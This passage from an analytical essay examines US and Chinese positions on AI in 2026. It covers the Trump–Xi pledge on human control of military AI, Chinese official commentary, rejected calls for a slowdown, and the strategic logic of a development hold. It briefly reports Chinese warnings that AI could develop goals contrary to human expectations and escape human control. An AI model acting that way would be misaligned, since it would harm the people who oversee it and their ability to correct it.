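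After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would restrict how armed forces use AI, but not which AI each country builds. It would be very hard to verify, because a foreign observer can't see whether an officer or a program chose a target. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

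Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". But China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). If the two governments can't yet publish the same account of what they agreed, they are far from agreeing on what would count as a violation.

### What each side says it believes

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* traces the American chip export controls of 2023 and January 2025 to the breakout argument that delaying rivals by a few years would let American companies reach superintelligence first. Reaching it first was expected to give the United States a "permanent and decisive" economic, technological and military advantage. The Trump administration repealed the January 2025 rule in May 2025, so belief in a decisive lead has not produced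 a consistent policy even in the country most likely to win one.

Chinese officials have increasingly acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI. Four days before Trump spoke about guardrails, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the researcher Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article did not call for slower development, and it may reflect the journal's view more than a change in policy.

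Other official writing treats speed and safety as compatible. A July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website (求是网), *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), takes its title from Xi's remark that AI should run both fast and steadily. It describes stability without speed as stagnation, and speed without stability as recklessness. Another commentary on the site, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* by 钟 (2026), published after the attack on Hugging Face, accepts that AI might escape human control. It blames American policy for paying too little attention to safety, and recommends speeding up governance while development continues.

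The *People's Daily* took a similar line in December. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), 张 calls for monitoring, audits and human backup for high-risk systems, from initial research to retirement. This programme for managing risk is detailed, and parts of it resemble the White House accord, but it includes no limit on capability.

When American executives called for a slowdown in September, Beijing refused. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI that same weekend, including a threat to the political regime's security. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) suggests that Beijing worries more immediately about people using AI to tear society apart than about AI killing everyone. That fear gives Beijing a much stronger reason to control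 how people use AI in China than to join a hold.

Chinese companies are pursuing recursive self-improvement, which would make a breakout fast. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist describes recursive self-improvement as a very plain idea. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

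If Chinese leaders think the same way, they would put p and D fairly low. They would then have little reason to break out of a hold to pursue permanent dominance, but also little reason to risk a war to stop an American breakout. They might see no need for a hold at all. If they came to believe in an intelligence explosion, as the *Qiushi* article suggests some already do, they would have more reason to fear both the technology and the United States.

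Public statements are weak evidence of what either government believes. A country that is behind and hopes to catch up has reason to dismiss calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, even if it privately shares the fear. The leading country can sincerely want a slowdown while also recognizing that it would preserve its lead.
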